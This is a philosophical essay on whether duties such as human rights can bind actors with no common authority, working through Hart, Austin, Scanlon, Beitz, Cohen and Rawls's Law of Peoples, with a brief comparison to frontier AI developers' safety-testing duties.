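# Enforcing binding duties on actors with no common authority

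## What makes a duty binding, and what does a common authority add?

A duty is a requirement to do something, or to refrain from it, whether or not one wants to. For most legal duties, a legislature lays the duty down, courts interpret it and officials punish those who break it. Duties between states, and the duties that human rights place on states, lack most of this backing because there is no world government to act as a common authority. A common authority is a third party entitled and able to impose duties on all the actors concerned, judge their disputes and enforce its rulings. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether duties without one are binding and, if so, why.

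A domestic example shows what a common authority adds. Suppose forty factories in one country press sheet metal, and unguarded presses sometimes crush workers' hands. A steel guard prevents this but slows production by three per cent. Parliament passes a law requiring a guard on every press.

The law settles what the duty requires. A decent owner already knew that he should not maim his workers, but he needed the law to know whether a painted line on the floor was enough or a steel cage was required. The same standard applies to all forty owners, including any who think guards are a waste of money and never agreed to them. If an owner and an inspector disagree about whether a cage is adequate, a court decides, and its decision stands even if the owner thinks it is wrong. An owner who carries on without guards pays a fine or loses his licence.

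All this gives each owner assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the others will comply if he does. An owner may be willing to give up three per cent of his output to protect his workers' hands, but not while thirty-nine competitors undercut him, so the fine matters to him mainly as a threat to the others.

If there is no state and the owners adopt the same rule, word for word, through their own association, nobody has the power to settle what it means or to amend it against a member's wishes. An owner who declines to join has agreed to nothing. When two members disagree about a cage, each judges his own case. Members can refuse to do business with an offender (a form of outcasting, which is punishment by withholding the benefits of cooperation), but whoever refuses loses some trade, so each would rather somebody else did it. Assurance weakens most, since it depended on everything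 else. The reason for having guards remains, because the presses still crush hands.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart described what a society lacks without a common authority. He imagined one with no legislature, courts or officials, which lives only by primary rules, meaning rules that require people to do or not to do things. Nobody in it can settle doubts about what the rules are or how far they reach. Nobody can change them deliberately, so they grow and decay only with habit. And because only diffuse social pressure maintains the rules, quarrels over whether someone broke one drag on, and injured parties take their own revenge. Hart's remedy is to add secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. A "rule of recognition" provides a test of what counts as a rule of the group, rules of change empower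 somebody to make and repeal rules, and rules of adjudication empower somebody to decide whether a rule has been broken.

Hart thought the lack of an official body to decide whether a rule had been broken was a much more serious defect than the lack of official punishers, and he noted that many societies had such a body long before they took punishment out of private hands. A common authority can therefore determine breaches without also punishing them. The forty owners would gain a good deal from an arbitrator whose rulings they all accepted, even if no bailiffs enforced them. But Hart thought that only a small community, closely knit by kinship and shared belief and living in a stable environment, could manage without any officials. Even there, the people who reject the rules must be a minority, or they would have too little to fear from the rest.

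### Three claims in one word

To call a duty binding is to make at least one of three claims, and arguments about international duties often slide between them:

- The actor has the duty, i.e. it has decisive reason to comply whether or not it wants to.
- Others may rightly hold the actor to the duty, for instance by demanding compliance or penalising breach.
- Somebody will in fact hold the actor to it.

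Even in ordinary cases, some of the claims can be true while others are false. An owner who has bribed the inspector still has the duty to fit guards, and the courts would be right to fine him, but nobody will. If a gang threatens to burn down any factory that does not paint its gates green, the gang will make the owner comply, though he has no duty to paint them and the gang has no right to demand it. A competitor who notices missing guards may complain to the inspector, but he may not chain up the presses, or impose a fine and keep the money, even though the owner plainly has the duty.

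The competitor's position becomes awkward once the state has gone. When a state disappears, its entitlement to punish disappears along with its force, and among forty equal owners it is unclear who may punish whom, and for what. The same difficulty arises between states. A government that threatens its neighbour over the treatment of prisoners may believe it is upholding a duty, while the neighbour sees the threat as much like the gang's.

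It helps to use "binding duty" only for the claim about reasons, and "enforcement" for making a breach disadvantageous or impossible, whether a third party or the other actors do this.

### Austin and Hart on sanctions

The English jurist John Austin's influential theory rules out that separation because it defines a duty by the punishment. Many consider Austin (1790–1859) the creator of analytical jurisprudence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*. *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) defines a command as a wish expressed by someone who has the power and purpose to inflict some evil if the other party disregards it. For Austin, that evil is the sanction, and to have a duty is to be liable to it, so command, duty and sanction are names for one complex idea. A law is a command that covers a whole class of acts. The law that lawyers study consists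 of the laws that political superiors set for political inferiors, where "superior" means only the one with the might.

For Austin, even the smallest chance of the smallest evil is enough to create a duty. But the sanction has to be an evil, not a reward, and somebody has to intend it. A statute that declares an act a crime but attaches no punishment amounts to advice and "is not binding".

By this test much of international law is not law, because opinion, rather than a sovereign, sets and enforces it. Austin called it "positive morality", "positive" because human beings made the rules, whether good or bad. He accepted that positive morality also imposes duties on states, though without the surer sanction that a sovereign can supply. But his definition of duty oddly implies that a state so strong that nobody could or would harm it has no duties, except any imposed by divine law.

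Hart replied with the case of a gunman who orders B to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If B gives in, we would say that he was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to, although every element of Austin's command is present. Saying that B "was obliged" is mainly a remark about his beliefs and motives, and it normally implies that he handed the money over. By contrast, a man whom the army has called up has an obligation to report even if he is certain that nobody will ever find him, and whether or not he turns up.

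Austin could answer that his definition concerns the chance of suffering, regardless of how B feels about it. Hart had two objections. First, if having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, it would be a contradiction to say that a man had a duty to report for service but had bribed the court and ran no risk. Yet people say such things and are understood. Lowering the threshold to the smallest chance does not solve the problem, because a good enough bribe may leave no chance. Hart's second, more fundamental objection was that a theory that treats a breach merely as a sign that punishment will follow leaves out that, for people who accept the rule, the breach is a reason to punish. He compared this to watching a traffic signal and noting that cars tend to stop when it turns red, without grasping that the drivers take the red light as a reason to stop.

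On Hart's account, a rule imposes an obligation when the general demand for conformity is insistent and the pressure on offenders is great. People usually apply such pressure because they believe the rule is necessary to social life, and they recognise that it may require conduct against one's own wishes. The pressure need not be organised or physical, since disapproval and shame can be enough.

A duty can therefore exist without a central punisher, though it still depends on some pressure. Hart conceded that, at least within a state, there might be little or no point in telling particular people what their obligations are unless sanctions generally followed offences. His account also describes only how a group treats a rule. A group can press very hard for a foolish rule, so pressure alone does not show that anyone has decisive reason to obey. Long before Hart, Hobbes and Kant had taken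 up the further question of whether a sound rule still binds an actor when others break it with impunity.

Hart observed in his opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, that there is no international legislature, no court that can try a state without its prior consent and no effective central system of sanctions. He still counted international law as law. Lefkowitz (2020), in *H.L.A. Hart*, argues that it is a misreading to call Hart a sceptic, since he denied only that international law is a legal system. Its rules bind states, but on Hart's view they are merely a set, with no accepted test that unites them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, the mainstream view among legal philosophers today is that the concept of law does not include coercion, though Schauer dissents. The entry also raises a good objection to Hart's comparison between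 international law and the rules of a simple society. With fewer than two hundred members, the community of states is small, but states lack the ties of kinship and belief that he thought such a society needed, and they are far less equal in strength than he assumed its members to be.

A rule might still cover every actor without a common authority. In *International Law*, an EJIL: Talk! blog post on Hart's treatment of the subject, Haque supposes that states came to accept that any treaty ratified by two-thirds of them binds them all. That would allow general legislation without a standing legislature. States have accepted no such rule, and it would not provide for judging or punishing violations, but the example shows that extending a duty to unwilling actors does not necessarily require a ruler.

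### Human rights and the states that owe them

Human rights are norms meant to protect all people from severe political, legal and social abuses. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, and it became a model for many national constitutions (Cruft, Liao and Renzo, *The Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights*, 2015). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* sorts the declaration's rights into six families: security against murder and torture, due process, basic liberties, political participation, equality, and economic and social rights such as education and an adequate standard of living. These rights entered international law slowly, largely through two 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

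A state that joins the first covenant undertakes, with immediate effect, to respect the listed rights and ensure them to everyone within its territory. A state that joins the second undertakes to "take steps", as far as its resources allow, towards realising the rights fully over time. Both covenants place the duties on states, and the people each state must protect are mostly its own residents. Some philosophers assign the duties more widely. On the older natural-rights view, which Cruft and colleagues trace to Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke, these duties fall on every able person in the appropriate circumstances.

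Compared with the factory law, this arrangement has a written standard but little else. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. Custom reaches further, and no state may derogate from the prohibitions on torture, genocide and apartheid. There are more international courts than ever, including some for human rights, but no central mechanism can settle disputes without the consent of states. In matters of peace and security, the United Nations Security Council can authorise force and make decisions that bind all member states. However, any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many serious breaches of the peace against which the Council has taken no enforcement action. Some enforcement is domestic. The United Kingdom, for example, incorporated the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law in 1998,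 so British courts apply it. The enforcer is then part of the state that owes the duty, so this works only as long as that state lets its courts rule against it.

Defenders of international law often cite Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all the time. Goldsmith and Posner doubt that the law causes this compliance, since states may simply be doing what suits them. Even if Henkin is right about international law in general, human rights are a harder case. Hart suggested that states need sanctions less than individuals do, because violence between states is hard to hide. But police abuse of a prisoner is easy to hide, and it usually gives no other state a loss of its own to respond to.

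States' human rights duties are thus one test of whether a duty can bind every actor of a kind without a common authority, and the one philosophers have studied most. A newer test is the safety duties of frontier AI developers, the companies and public bodies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. These duties include testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Each developer, unlike a state, has a government above it, but no single government stands above them all. In one respect, developers resemble the factory owners more than states do. A developer that spends three months on tests while a rival releases immediately may lose customers and its place in the field, whereas a state that stops torturing prisoners usually loses little if its neighbour continues. Developers therefore have more reason to ask what the others will do.

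## What does it mean for an account of human rights to be neutral?

If human rights place duties on every state, they bind states whose religion and politics differ from those of the people who wrote the list. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration, the Saudi Arabian delegation objected to Article 16, on free choice in marriage. Saudi Arabia was later one of eight states that abstained when the General Assembly adopted the declaration. The historian Michael Ignatieff, writing in Foreign Affairs, treated the objection as the start of a continuing Islamic challenge to human rights, and described separate challenges from East Asia and from within the West. These challenges reflect a worry that human rights are parochial, because a list of rights drawn from liberal constitutions looks like one culture's politics imposed on everybody else.

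This disagreement would matter less if there were a common authority. Parliament could bind even the factory owners who disagreed with it, but nobody is entitled to legislate for all states. A government that rejects a standard can therefore ask why it should accept one it never adopted, and the fact that other countries have it in their constitutions does not answer that question. For this reason, some philosophers have looked for a neutral account of human rights, one whose list of rights should be acceptable across different political systems and ideologies.

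The history of human rights is less Western than the worry implies. In his Tanner Lectures, Ignatieff connected their rise after 1948 with the struggles of Europe's colonies for independence and of black Americans for civil rights. So the people who gained from the idea included some whom Western states had ruled or mistreated. But this does not show that every right on the list suits every society, and the origin of a standard does not determine whether others have reason to accept it.

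### Shared rights and acceptable rights

In *Human Rights as a Common Concern* (2001), the political theorist Charles Beitz distinguished two possible meanings of neutrality. Human rights might be neutral because the world's moral traditions already share them, or because it is reasonable for people of any tradition to accept them, even if some traditions do not yet do so.

The rights that all major traditions share can differ from the rights that their members have good reason to accept. If one major tradition lets fathers choose their daughters' husbands, for example, free choice in marriage is not a shared right. But members of that tradition might still have good reason to accept it. If they regard marriage as a contract and believe that nobody can be forced into a contract, their own beliefs support free choice despite their customs.

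Both kinds of neutrality have problems when there is no common authority. If a neutral standard is one that all traditions already share, nobody has to impose it, and a government that breaks it breaks a standard that it professes. However, every tradition then has a veto, so if one of them approved of slavery, freedom from slavery would not be a human right. This makes agreement a poor basis for duties that are supposed to bind the unwilling. If a neutral standard is instead one that everyone could reasonably accept, no tradition has a veto, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable to accept, and equal states will each judge for themselves.

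### Scanlon's argument

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote about neutrality in a 1979 essay, when the subject had become a practical concern in Washington. In a speech quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Human Rights and Foreign Policy* (1977), President Carter had told the United Nations that no member could claim that mistreating its citizens was "solely its own business". Scanlon's essay first appeared in a volume on human rights and American foreign policy, which also had chapters on foreign aid, intervention and the quality of information about violations, according to Open Library.

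Scanlon (2003), in the reprinted version of *Human rights as a neutral concern*, starts from the thesis that human rights should be an important determinant of foreign policy. He supports it by treating human rights as a particularly important class of moral considerations. On this view, a government that violates them grossly and systematically falls below the minimum that political institutions must meet, which is worse than missing an ideal. In the factory, a press without a guard falls below such a minimum, whereas a canteen with bad food only misses an ideal. An outsider who complains about the press is not simply trying to make the factory more like his own.

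These minimum standards also apply to virtually all countries, whatever their political traditions or level of economic development, and whether or not they have written the standards into law. On Scanlon's account, a state's duty to respect human rights therefore does not come from its consent, unlike its duties under treaties that bind only the states that have joined.

Scanlon also claims that human rights are not controversial in the way that other political and economic issues are. His evidence is that countries with otherwise very different political principles recognise the central rights in their constitutions. He does not mean that everyone respects these rights, or that people fully agree on what they entail. He is appealing to actual agreement, but since the standards apply even to countries that do not recognise them, the agreement shows only that the standards do not belong to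 one political camp.

He adds that governments of both left and right violate human rights, so a policy against violations will have targets on both sides. This is weaker evidence than the constitutions, because it shows only that the policy can be even-handed. Governments of every kind might also break a foolish rule, and that would give nobody a reason to follow it.

Scanlon concludes from these points that a government can act on human rights without taking a side in the world's main political and economic divisions. This neutrality is narrower than the worry about parochialism requires. In 1979 the main division was between capitalist and communist states, and both could condemn arbitrary imprisonment while disagreeing with the Saudi delegation about marriage. Left-wing and right-wing constitutions might also agree because they share European sources. Scanlon therefore needed a separate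 answer to the cultural objection.

### Torture and multi-party elections

Torture is the easy case for Scanlon's argument, because a donor can make aid conditional on ending it without taking a side between capitalism and communism. A state that tortures its prisoners falls below any plausible minimum, and governments that do it usually deny it or call it something else. The Soviet constitution of 1977 guaranteed citizens the inviolability of the person, as many liberal constitutions do. In the 1970s, a right-wing junta in Chile and a Marxist one in Ethiopia both tortured people.

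Multi-party elections satisfy one of Scanlon's points, because governments of both left and right have abolished them. But a one-party state does not see the lack of rival parties as a lapse from its own principles. Article 6 of the Soviet constitution, for example, made the Communist Party the leading force in society. A donor that insists on rival parties therefore takes the liberal side in the dispute that neutral grounds are supposed to avoid. It is also less clear that a state without rival parties falls below a minimum if it protects its people and consults them in other ways. So a neutral list would include freedom from torture but not multi-party elections.

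However, this result depends heavily on how the right is worded. The same Soviet constitution provided for elections by universal suffrage and secret ballot, and the Universal Declaration calls for "periodic and genuine elections" without mentioning parties. A right to periodic elections is therefore widely recognized on paper, much more so than a right to choose between parties. The ban on torture has the same problem, since governments that accept it can disagree about whether flogging counts. Scanlon allows for disagreement about what the rights entail, but agreement on the wording matters less as that disagreement grows.

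Meckled-Garcia (2004) argues in *International justice, human rights and neutrality* that neutrality alone cannot explain why human rights are fewer than the rights of citizens in a liberal state.

### Who may act on a neutral ground?

Scanlon starts from minimum standards that apply to any government that might torture, but his conclusion concerns outside governments, which have to decide whether to spend money or offend an ally for the sake of another country's prisoners. Showing that these governments may rightly hold the torturer to its duty answers the complaint that they are only promoting their own politics. But it does not settle which of them may act, whether they may go beyond withholding aid, or who decides that a violation has taken place.

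In 1977 the Carter administration cut aid to Argentina and Uruguay, which had right-wing military governments, and to Ethiopia, which had a Marxist one. It was also concerned about human rights in South Korea, but kept up aid there because of its security commitments. The cuts fell on both left and right, as Scanlon's argument would suggest, but a single government decided which violators would lose aid. Withholding a benefit also gives little leverage over a government that is prepared to do without it. Argentina and Uruguay both protested, and Argentina rejected the military credits it had left.

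A critic may say that such pressure is moral imperialism, because human rights are Western and other cultures live by other rules. Smith, in *A Contractualist Moral Philosophy*, a review of the collection that reprints the essay, reports two replies from Scanlon. The first is that the critic only seems tolerant, since objecting to helping victims of violations because "they" are culturally different from us reveals an attitude of cultural and moral superiority. The second is that anyone who wants to "let each society decide for itself" should support human rights. One can see why, since a government that jails everyone who disagrees with it is deciding in place of the society.

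The reply about superiority answers a critic who thinks that torture is acceptable in some cultures, but not one who thinks that torture is wrong everywhere and does not trust a former colonial power to punish it. The reply about letting societies decide is stronger, though it is awkward for a neutral list. If it matters that a society decides for itself, its members need to be able to speak, organise and perhaps replace their rulers, which comes close to requiring the elections that a neutral list was going to leave out.

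### Beitz against neutral content

Beitz objected that human rights doctrine, as governments and international organisations use it, is not neutral in content. Besides protection from violence, the declaration and the covenants include political participation and equality before the law, which conflict with arrangements that some traditions endorse. Beitz thought it a mistake to shorten the list for this reason. He defended the broad view of human rights found in international practice, and his test case was the right to democratic institutions, one of the most disputed. He saw human rights as a standard for criticising and reforming institutions, which would be of little use if it contained only what every tradition already accepted.

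The objection damages the idea that human rights are whatever the traditions share. It does less damage to the idea of reasonable acceptance, since members of a tradition can have good reason to accept a right that its customs violate. Cohen relies on this difference in *Minimalism About Human Rights*.

### Cohen on modest reasons and a long list

Ignatieff argued that human rights can command universal assent only as a "thin" theory of what is right, concerned mainly with bodily security, meaning protection from torture, beatings, killing and rape. He called this minimalism "the most we can hope for". Joshua Cohen replied that Ignatieff had conflated two kinds of minimalism. Substantive minimalism keeps the list of rights short, while justificatory minimalism states the rights and the case for them without relying on any particular religion or philosophy. Cohen accepted justificatory minimalism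 but denied that it leads to a short list.

The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions leading to the declaration, expressed the idea when he said, "we agree about the rights, but on condition that no one asks us why". The United Nations rejected proposals to mention God or nature in the text, but it did not declare such beliefs false. Believers could still hold that God is the source of human rights and work out for themselves how the rights fitted their wider view.

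Cohen admits that if the reasons for human rights had to come from what all traditions now share, they might support little more than bodily security. He starts instead from the idea of membership. Treating someone as a member of a political society means giving her interests due consideration, both in how the society makes decisions and in what it decides. A government that ignores some people's interests treats them as outsiders, even if it never physically harms them. Membership therefore supports rights to things like education and an adequate standard of living, which people need to take part in their society.

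Each tradition then has to find its own reasons for accepting these rights, and may have to rethink some of its doctrines to do so. Cohen's example is the Catholic Church, which used to hold that "error has no rights" because human dignity depended on adherence to the truth. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, it concluded that people should seek the truth freely and that their dignity required immunity from coercion, though it still believed that there was one true religion.

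Cohen thinks that Confucians could do something similar. Their tradition starts from duties between people, such as those between parents and children or rulers and subjects, and its classical texts contain no concept of human rights. But someone who is arbitrarily arrested, or too poor to eat, cannot carry out her duties to her family, so she can demand security and subsistence in order to fulfil them. Officials also have a duty to care for the common good, which they can hardly fulfil while they torture or starve their subjects. Confucians can accept these arguments without thinking of people as free individuals who choose their own ends.

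The Islamic case is harder because, on one reading, God has laid down a detailed law for every circumstance and told believers to command right and forbid wrong. This may seem to imply that only people with correct opinions should be free to express them. Cohen offers another reading, which distinguishes God's law from fallible human interpretations of it and leaves the final judgment of belief to God. He cites the Qur'anic principle of "no compulsion in religion" and a verse in which God chose not to make humanity a single people. On this reading, believers have reason to extend basic rights to those they think mistaken.

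Cohen leaves it to Confucians and Muslims to argue about whether these are the best readings of their traditions. His examples show that people in very different traditions could accept a fairly long list of rights without becoming liberals. But they do not show that a government committed to the stricter reading of Islam already has a reason to accept it. Membership is also not neutral in its results, because it rules out any system in which some people's interests count for nothing.

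Even so, Cohen's list of human rights, like Rawls's, is shorter than a liberal constitution's. Cohen gives three reasons why human rights should require less than justice does. Societies have a claim to govern themselves. People can have an obligation to obey laws that are not fully just, so outsiders should be slow to press for changes. And reasonable people disagree about justice, which calls for some toleration. An Islamic democracy that restricted who could hold office or form a party might therefore be unjust without violating human rights. But self-government requires collective decisions to represent members' interests and opinions, so a state that gave its people no voice would not be self-governing. Cohen's position on multi-party elections is thus close to the neutral list's, but he bases it on respect for self-government and does not need every constitution to agree.

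Cohen also mentions a reason for a short list that does not depend on tolerance. A long list might overtax the resources available for monitoring and enforcing it. He holds that all peoples share responsibility for interpreting human rights, monitoring compliance and enforcing them, by means up to and including sanctions and force, though each society is more immediately responsible for its own conduct. When a government fails in that responsibility, many others may act, but none of them is assigned the task. Each has the same reason as the factory owners to leave the burden of punishing to someone else.

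## How does Rawls make human rights binding without a world government?

Cohen left the enforcement of human rights to all peoples together. In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) gave the task to the societies that already keep a reasonable set of international rules, and expected them to carry it out through their own organisations. He asked what rules a reasonably just liberal society could accept for its foreign policy, and whether societies that are not liberal could accept them too.

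The actors in Rawls's theory are "peoples" rather than states. He saw states as preoccupied with power, wealth and prestige. For three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, international law let them go to war for their own interests and treat the people inside their borders as they chose. A liberal people also has interests, such as its territory, security and self-respect, but it has a moral character too, so it offers other peoples fair terms of cooperation and keeps to them. By choosing peoples as the actors, Rawls gives the parties from the start some of the willingness to comply that a common authority would otherwise have to produce.

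### An agreement between peoples

The rules come from the original position, a thought experiment that Rawls first used for a single society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In it, representatives of the citizens choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides facts that might bias them. A representative who does not know whether his client is rich or poor has no reason to favour the rich.

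In the second original position, the parties represent liberal peoples. They know that conditions at home are good enough for a constitutional democracy, but not how large or strong their people is, or what natural resources it has. A representative who may be speaking for a very small country will not propose that large countries may annex small ones. The parties do not choose between rival theories, as they do in the domestic case. Rawls presents them with eight principles from the history and practice of international law, and they see no reason to depart from them. In outline:

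1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples respect this.
2. They keep their treaties and undertakings.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose unfavourable conditions prevent a just or decent political order.

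The parties debate only how to interpret these principles. They would not replace them with a rule to maximise total welfare, because no people would agree that another people's gains could outweigh its own hardships.

Rawls then repeats the exercise for nonliberal peoples he calls "decent". A decent people has no aggressive aims, and its legal system secures human rights and places genuine moral duties on everyone in its territory. Its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law follows an idea of justice that considers everyone's good. Its rulers consult every group in society through representative bodies and answer their objections. Representatives of such peoples would accept the same eight principles because they want security, trade and help in hard times, and do not seek conquest. Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples together "well-ordered".

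This agreement follows partly from Rawls's definition of a decent people, which includes respect for human rights and peaceful conduct. It still shows that a society could accept the principles without being liberal. This mattered to Rawls because he wanted to check that a liberal foreign policy is reasonable from a non-liberal point of view, not to prescribe domestic justice to anyone. He also had to explain why a society that treats its own members unequally may claim equality with other societies. He replied that universities can deal with one another as equals even if one elects its president and another chooses its president through a hierarchy of consultation.

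Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, reports that several critics, including Beitz and Thomas Pogge, have objected that the parties should represent individuals rather than societies. The international order has to be acceptable to the people who live under it, and their interests can differ from those of their societies. The objection is especially pressing for human rights, because a prisoner whom a government tortures has no representative of his own. Rawls answered that parties who represented individuals would give everyone the full rights of liberal citizens. Liberal foreign policy would then aim to make every society liberal, without anyone having examined whether a non-liberal society could be acceptable.

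### Why not a world state?

Rawls follows Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in rejecting a world government as the way to enforce the eight principles. He means a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He thought it would either become a global despotism or rule a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. Kant argued that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", and that a despotism on this scale would therefore eventually collapse into anarchy.

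Rawls offers little evidence that a world government would be a despotism or a fragile empire, beyond noting that Hume and other eighteenth-century writers shared Kant's view. They wrote before any democracy had governed hundreds of millions of people, as India's now does. The argument also applies only to a full government. A world court that could only decide whether a state had tortured its prisoners would be neither a despotism nor an empire.

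Rawls proposes cooperative organisations in place of a world state: one to keep trade fair, a bank from which peoples can borrow, and a "Confederation of Peoples" resembling an idealised United Nations. Some of these organisations may have the authority to condemn unjust domestic institutions and clear violations of human rights in any country, including those that never joined. In grave cases, they may try to correct these wrongs through economic sanctions or even military intervention.

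Rawls's arrangement restores much of the enforcement that a world government would provide, but it has no impartial procedure for deciding whether a particular government has committed a violation. Hart thought the lack of an official body to make such decisions was more serious than the lack of official punishers. Rawls does describe a forum in which well-ordered peoples form a common opinion of other regimes and expose those regimes' cruelties to public view. But these peoples would themselves judge whether a regime outside their group had violated human rights, and then decide what to do about it.

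### The short list

Rawls treats human rights as a special class of urgent rights. They include the right to life, which covers security and the means of subsistence, and the right to liberty, which covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. They also include the right to personal property and to formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases similarly. People must have enough liberty of conscience to practise their religion, though not necessarily as much as followers of the official religion have.

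Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation. These include the article on marriage to which the Saudi delegation objected, but not the articles on free expression and elections. He also accepts the rights in the conventions on genocide and apartheid. But he regards the statement that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity as a liberal aspiration, and he thinks the right to equal pay presupposes particular institutions. Critics such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan consider the list too short.

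Human rights have three roles in Rawls's account. A society must respect them to have decent institutions and a decent legal order. If it does respect them, other peoples are not justified in forceful intervention, whether through diplomatic and economic sanctions or, in grave cases, military force. The rights also limit the differences between peoples that others must accept. These roles have encouraged a foreign-policy reading, on which human rights guide how liberal states treat other states.

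Rawls wanted to justify his list of human rights without relying on a Western picture of the person, so he avoided saying that everyone has special moral powers or equal worth in the eyes of God. He argued that any system of social cooperation requires these rights. Where a government regularly violates them, people obey because they are forced to, as slaves are, and are not cooperating.

### What binds a state that never agreed?

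Rawls claims that human rights are "binding on all peoples and societies, including outlaw states". An outlaw state refuses to comply with a reasonable law of peoples. It has no representative in the second original position, and it may never have signed a human rights treaty. It cannot appeal to the principle that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them, because it is not a people in Rawls's sense.

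Katzer reports David Reidy's view that Rawls's human rights are distinctive because this short list of rights binds states before they consent to anything. On Reidy's reading, the longer lists in treaties bind mostly through consent, so one can support both. Katzer replies that consent to the treaties is less free than this suggests. For example, some governments consider human rights when they distribute development aid, which puts pressure on poorer states to join the treaties and comply with them.

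Reidy's distinction does not explain why the short list is binding. Its force cannot come from actual agreement, because the agreements in the original position are hypothetical and even liberal peoples never made them. A hypothetical agreement is at best a test of whether terms are fair. This leaves open why a regime that does not care about fairness has a reason to follow fair terms.

In an earlier essay, also called *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) contrasted his approach with John Locke's. For Locke, natural law binds everyone because God has legitimate authority over all creation. Rawls rested the authority of his own principles on practical reason, provided that the reasonable agents to whom they apply endorse them on reflection. In the book he was more cautious. He denied that he was deducing the principles from practical reason, and instead spelled out what reasonableness and decency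 involve and expected readers to agree. This may explain why the principles bind reasonable peoples. But an outlaw state has rejected reasonable terms, so it does not give the endorsement that this explanation relies on.

Rawls has two arguments that might apply even to a state that rejects human rights. The first is that the law of peoples requires only what a society could grant without accepting an inferior position, and no regime can dismiss equality between societies as a Western idea. A government that demands respect for its borders already relies on that equality. However, this argument supports a regime's duties to its neighbours much better than its duties to its prisoners, since it can consistently respect every border and torture people at home. The second argument, from cooperation, gives more support to duties at home. A government that rules by force alone cannot claim that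 its subjects owe it obedience as members of a common scheme. But this gives a junta no reason to change if it is content to rule by force and makes no such claim.

Rawls justifies interfering with outlaw states by saying that liberal and decent peoples do not tolerate such states, which are aggressive and dangerous, and that everyone is safer if these states change. This gives others a reason to hold an outlaw state to its duty, but it does not show that the state itself has decisive reason to comply. It also hardly applies to a weak government that tortures people but threatens nobody abroad.

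Rawls could reply that a reason exists even if a regime refuses to recognise it. He denied that philosophy has to find an argument that convinces everybody, and an owner who thinks safety guards are a waste of money still has reason not to maim his workers. On this view, the torturer's duty would come from what he does to the prisoner, and the imagined agreement would only show that the standard is not parochial. This is probably Rawls's best answer, but it relies on a moral claim about what people may not do to one another, and he had declined to base human rights on a moral view of the person. He would have to leave each tradition to supply that claim for itself.

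### Assurance without an enforcer

Rawls writes that a people honours fair terms "when assured that other peoples will do so as well", and adds that it honours them even where it might profit by violating them. These claims are compatible because Rawls's peoples do not cheat but also do not let others exploit them. They resemble the factory owner who will gladly fit guards as long as his thirty-nine competitors do. Suppose two peoples agree to limit their catch in a shared sea. If one has good grounds to believe that the other is keeping to the limit, it does the same, although overfishing would be profitable. If it learns that the other is overfishing, it no longer has to keep to the limit.

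Rawls relies on what he calls moral learning rather than penalties from a common authority. When peoples keep the rules for some time and can see that the others intend to keep them, they come to trust one another. They also notice that the rules benefit them, and gradually accept the rules as an ideal of conduct. He compares this to religious toleration, which began as a truce between hostile faiths and later became a principle they shared.

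Moral learning depends on a record of compliance, so it helps little at the beginning or where nobody can observe what the others do. Both peoples in the fishing example may want to keep the agreement and still overfish because neither can count the other's catch. Trust between well-ordered peoples also gives them no assurance about an outlaw state.

Governments need little assurance of others' cooperation to respect human rights at home, but they need it to enforce those rights abroad, because an embargo that one country imposes alone may achieve nothing. Rawls says that larger peoples would pay larger dues to the confederation. He does not say who has to join an embargo or send soldiers, and he leaves the choice of measures to political judgment.

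### Four cases

Suppose a government closes its highest courts to members of a minority religion and later bans their worship. How outsiders may respond depends on how far the government goes and what kind of society it governs.

A liberal people owes its own citizens equal rights, so barring a minority from serving as judges would be a serious injustice by its own standards. Its voters and judges should correct it. Other peoples may criticise the exclusion but not impose sanctions, because access to high office is not on Rawls's list of human rights. A ban on the minority's worship would violate a human right, so other well-ordered peoples could condemn it and, if it were grave enough, take stronger action. A liberal society that goes to war for wealth or power also becomes an outlaw state.

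Kazanistan is a Muslim country that Rawls invented to show what a decent people might look like. Only Muslims can hold its highest political and judicial offices, but non-Muslims worship without fear and can rise to senior commands in the army. The rulers consult bodies representing every group, and protest has led to important reforms in women's rights. Kazanistan has the same duties to other peoples as a liberal people has, and it must respect human rights at home.

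While Kazanistan remains decent, nobody may use sanctions or force to make it liberal. Rawls says liberal governments should not even offer it subsidies to reform, though private citizens may raise money for that purpose. He thought a decent people was more likely to move towards liberal institutions if others respected it, and that contempt would cause resentment. If Kazanistan banned the minority's worship, it would no longer be decent and would lose this protection.

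Rawls did not claim that any such country exists. He accepted that if history showed that non-liberal governments are always or nearly always oppressive, this would justify requiring liberal democracy.

**A benevolent absolutism** respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful say in political decisions. An example would be a king who allows free worship and tortures nobody, but rules without consulting his people. Such a society is not well-ordered, but it may defend itself if attacked. Since it respects human rights, other peoples may not intervene by force or sanctions, but they do not owe it the full recognition they owe Kazanistan. Rawls does not say whether they may press it to consult its people, for instance by offering aid in return. He also defines the category inconsistently, saying in one place that benevolent absolutisms honour only "most" human rights, which would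 leave some of these societies open to sanctions.

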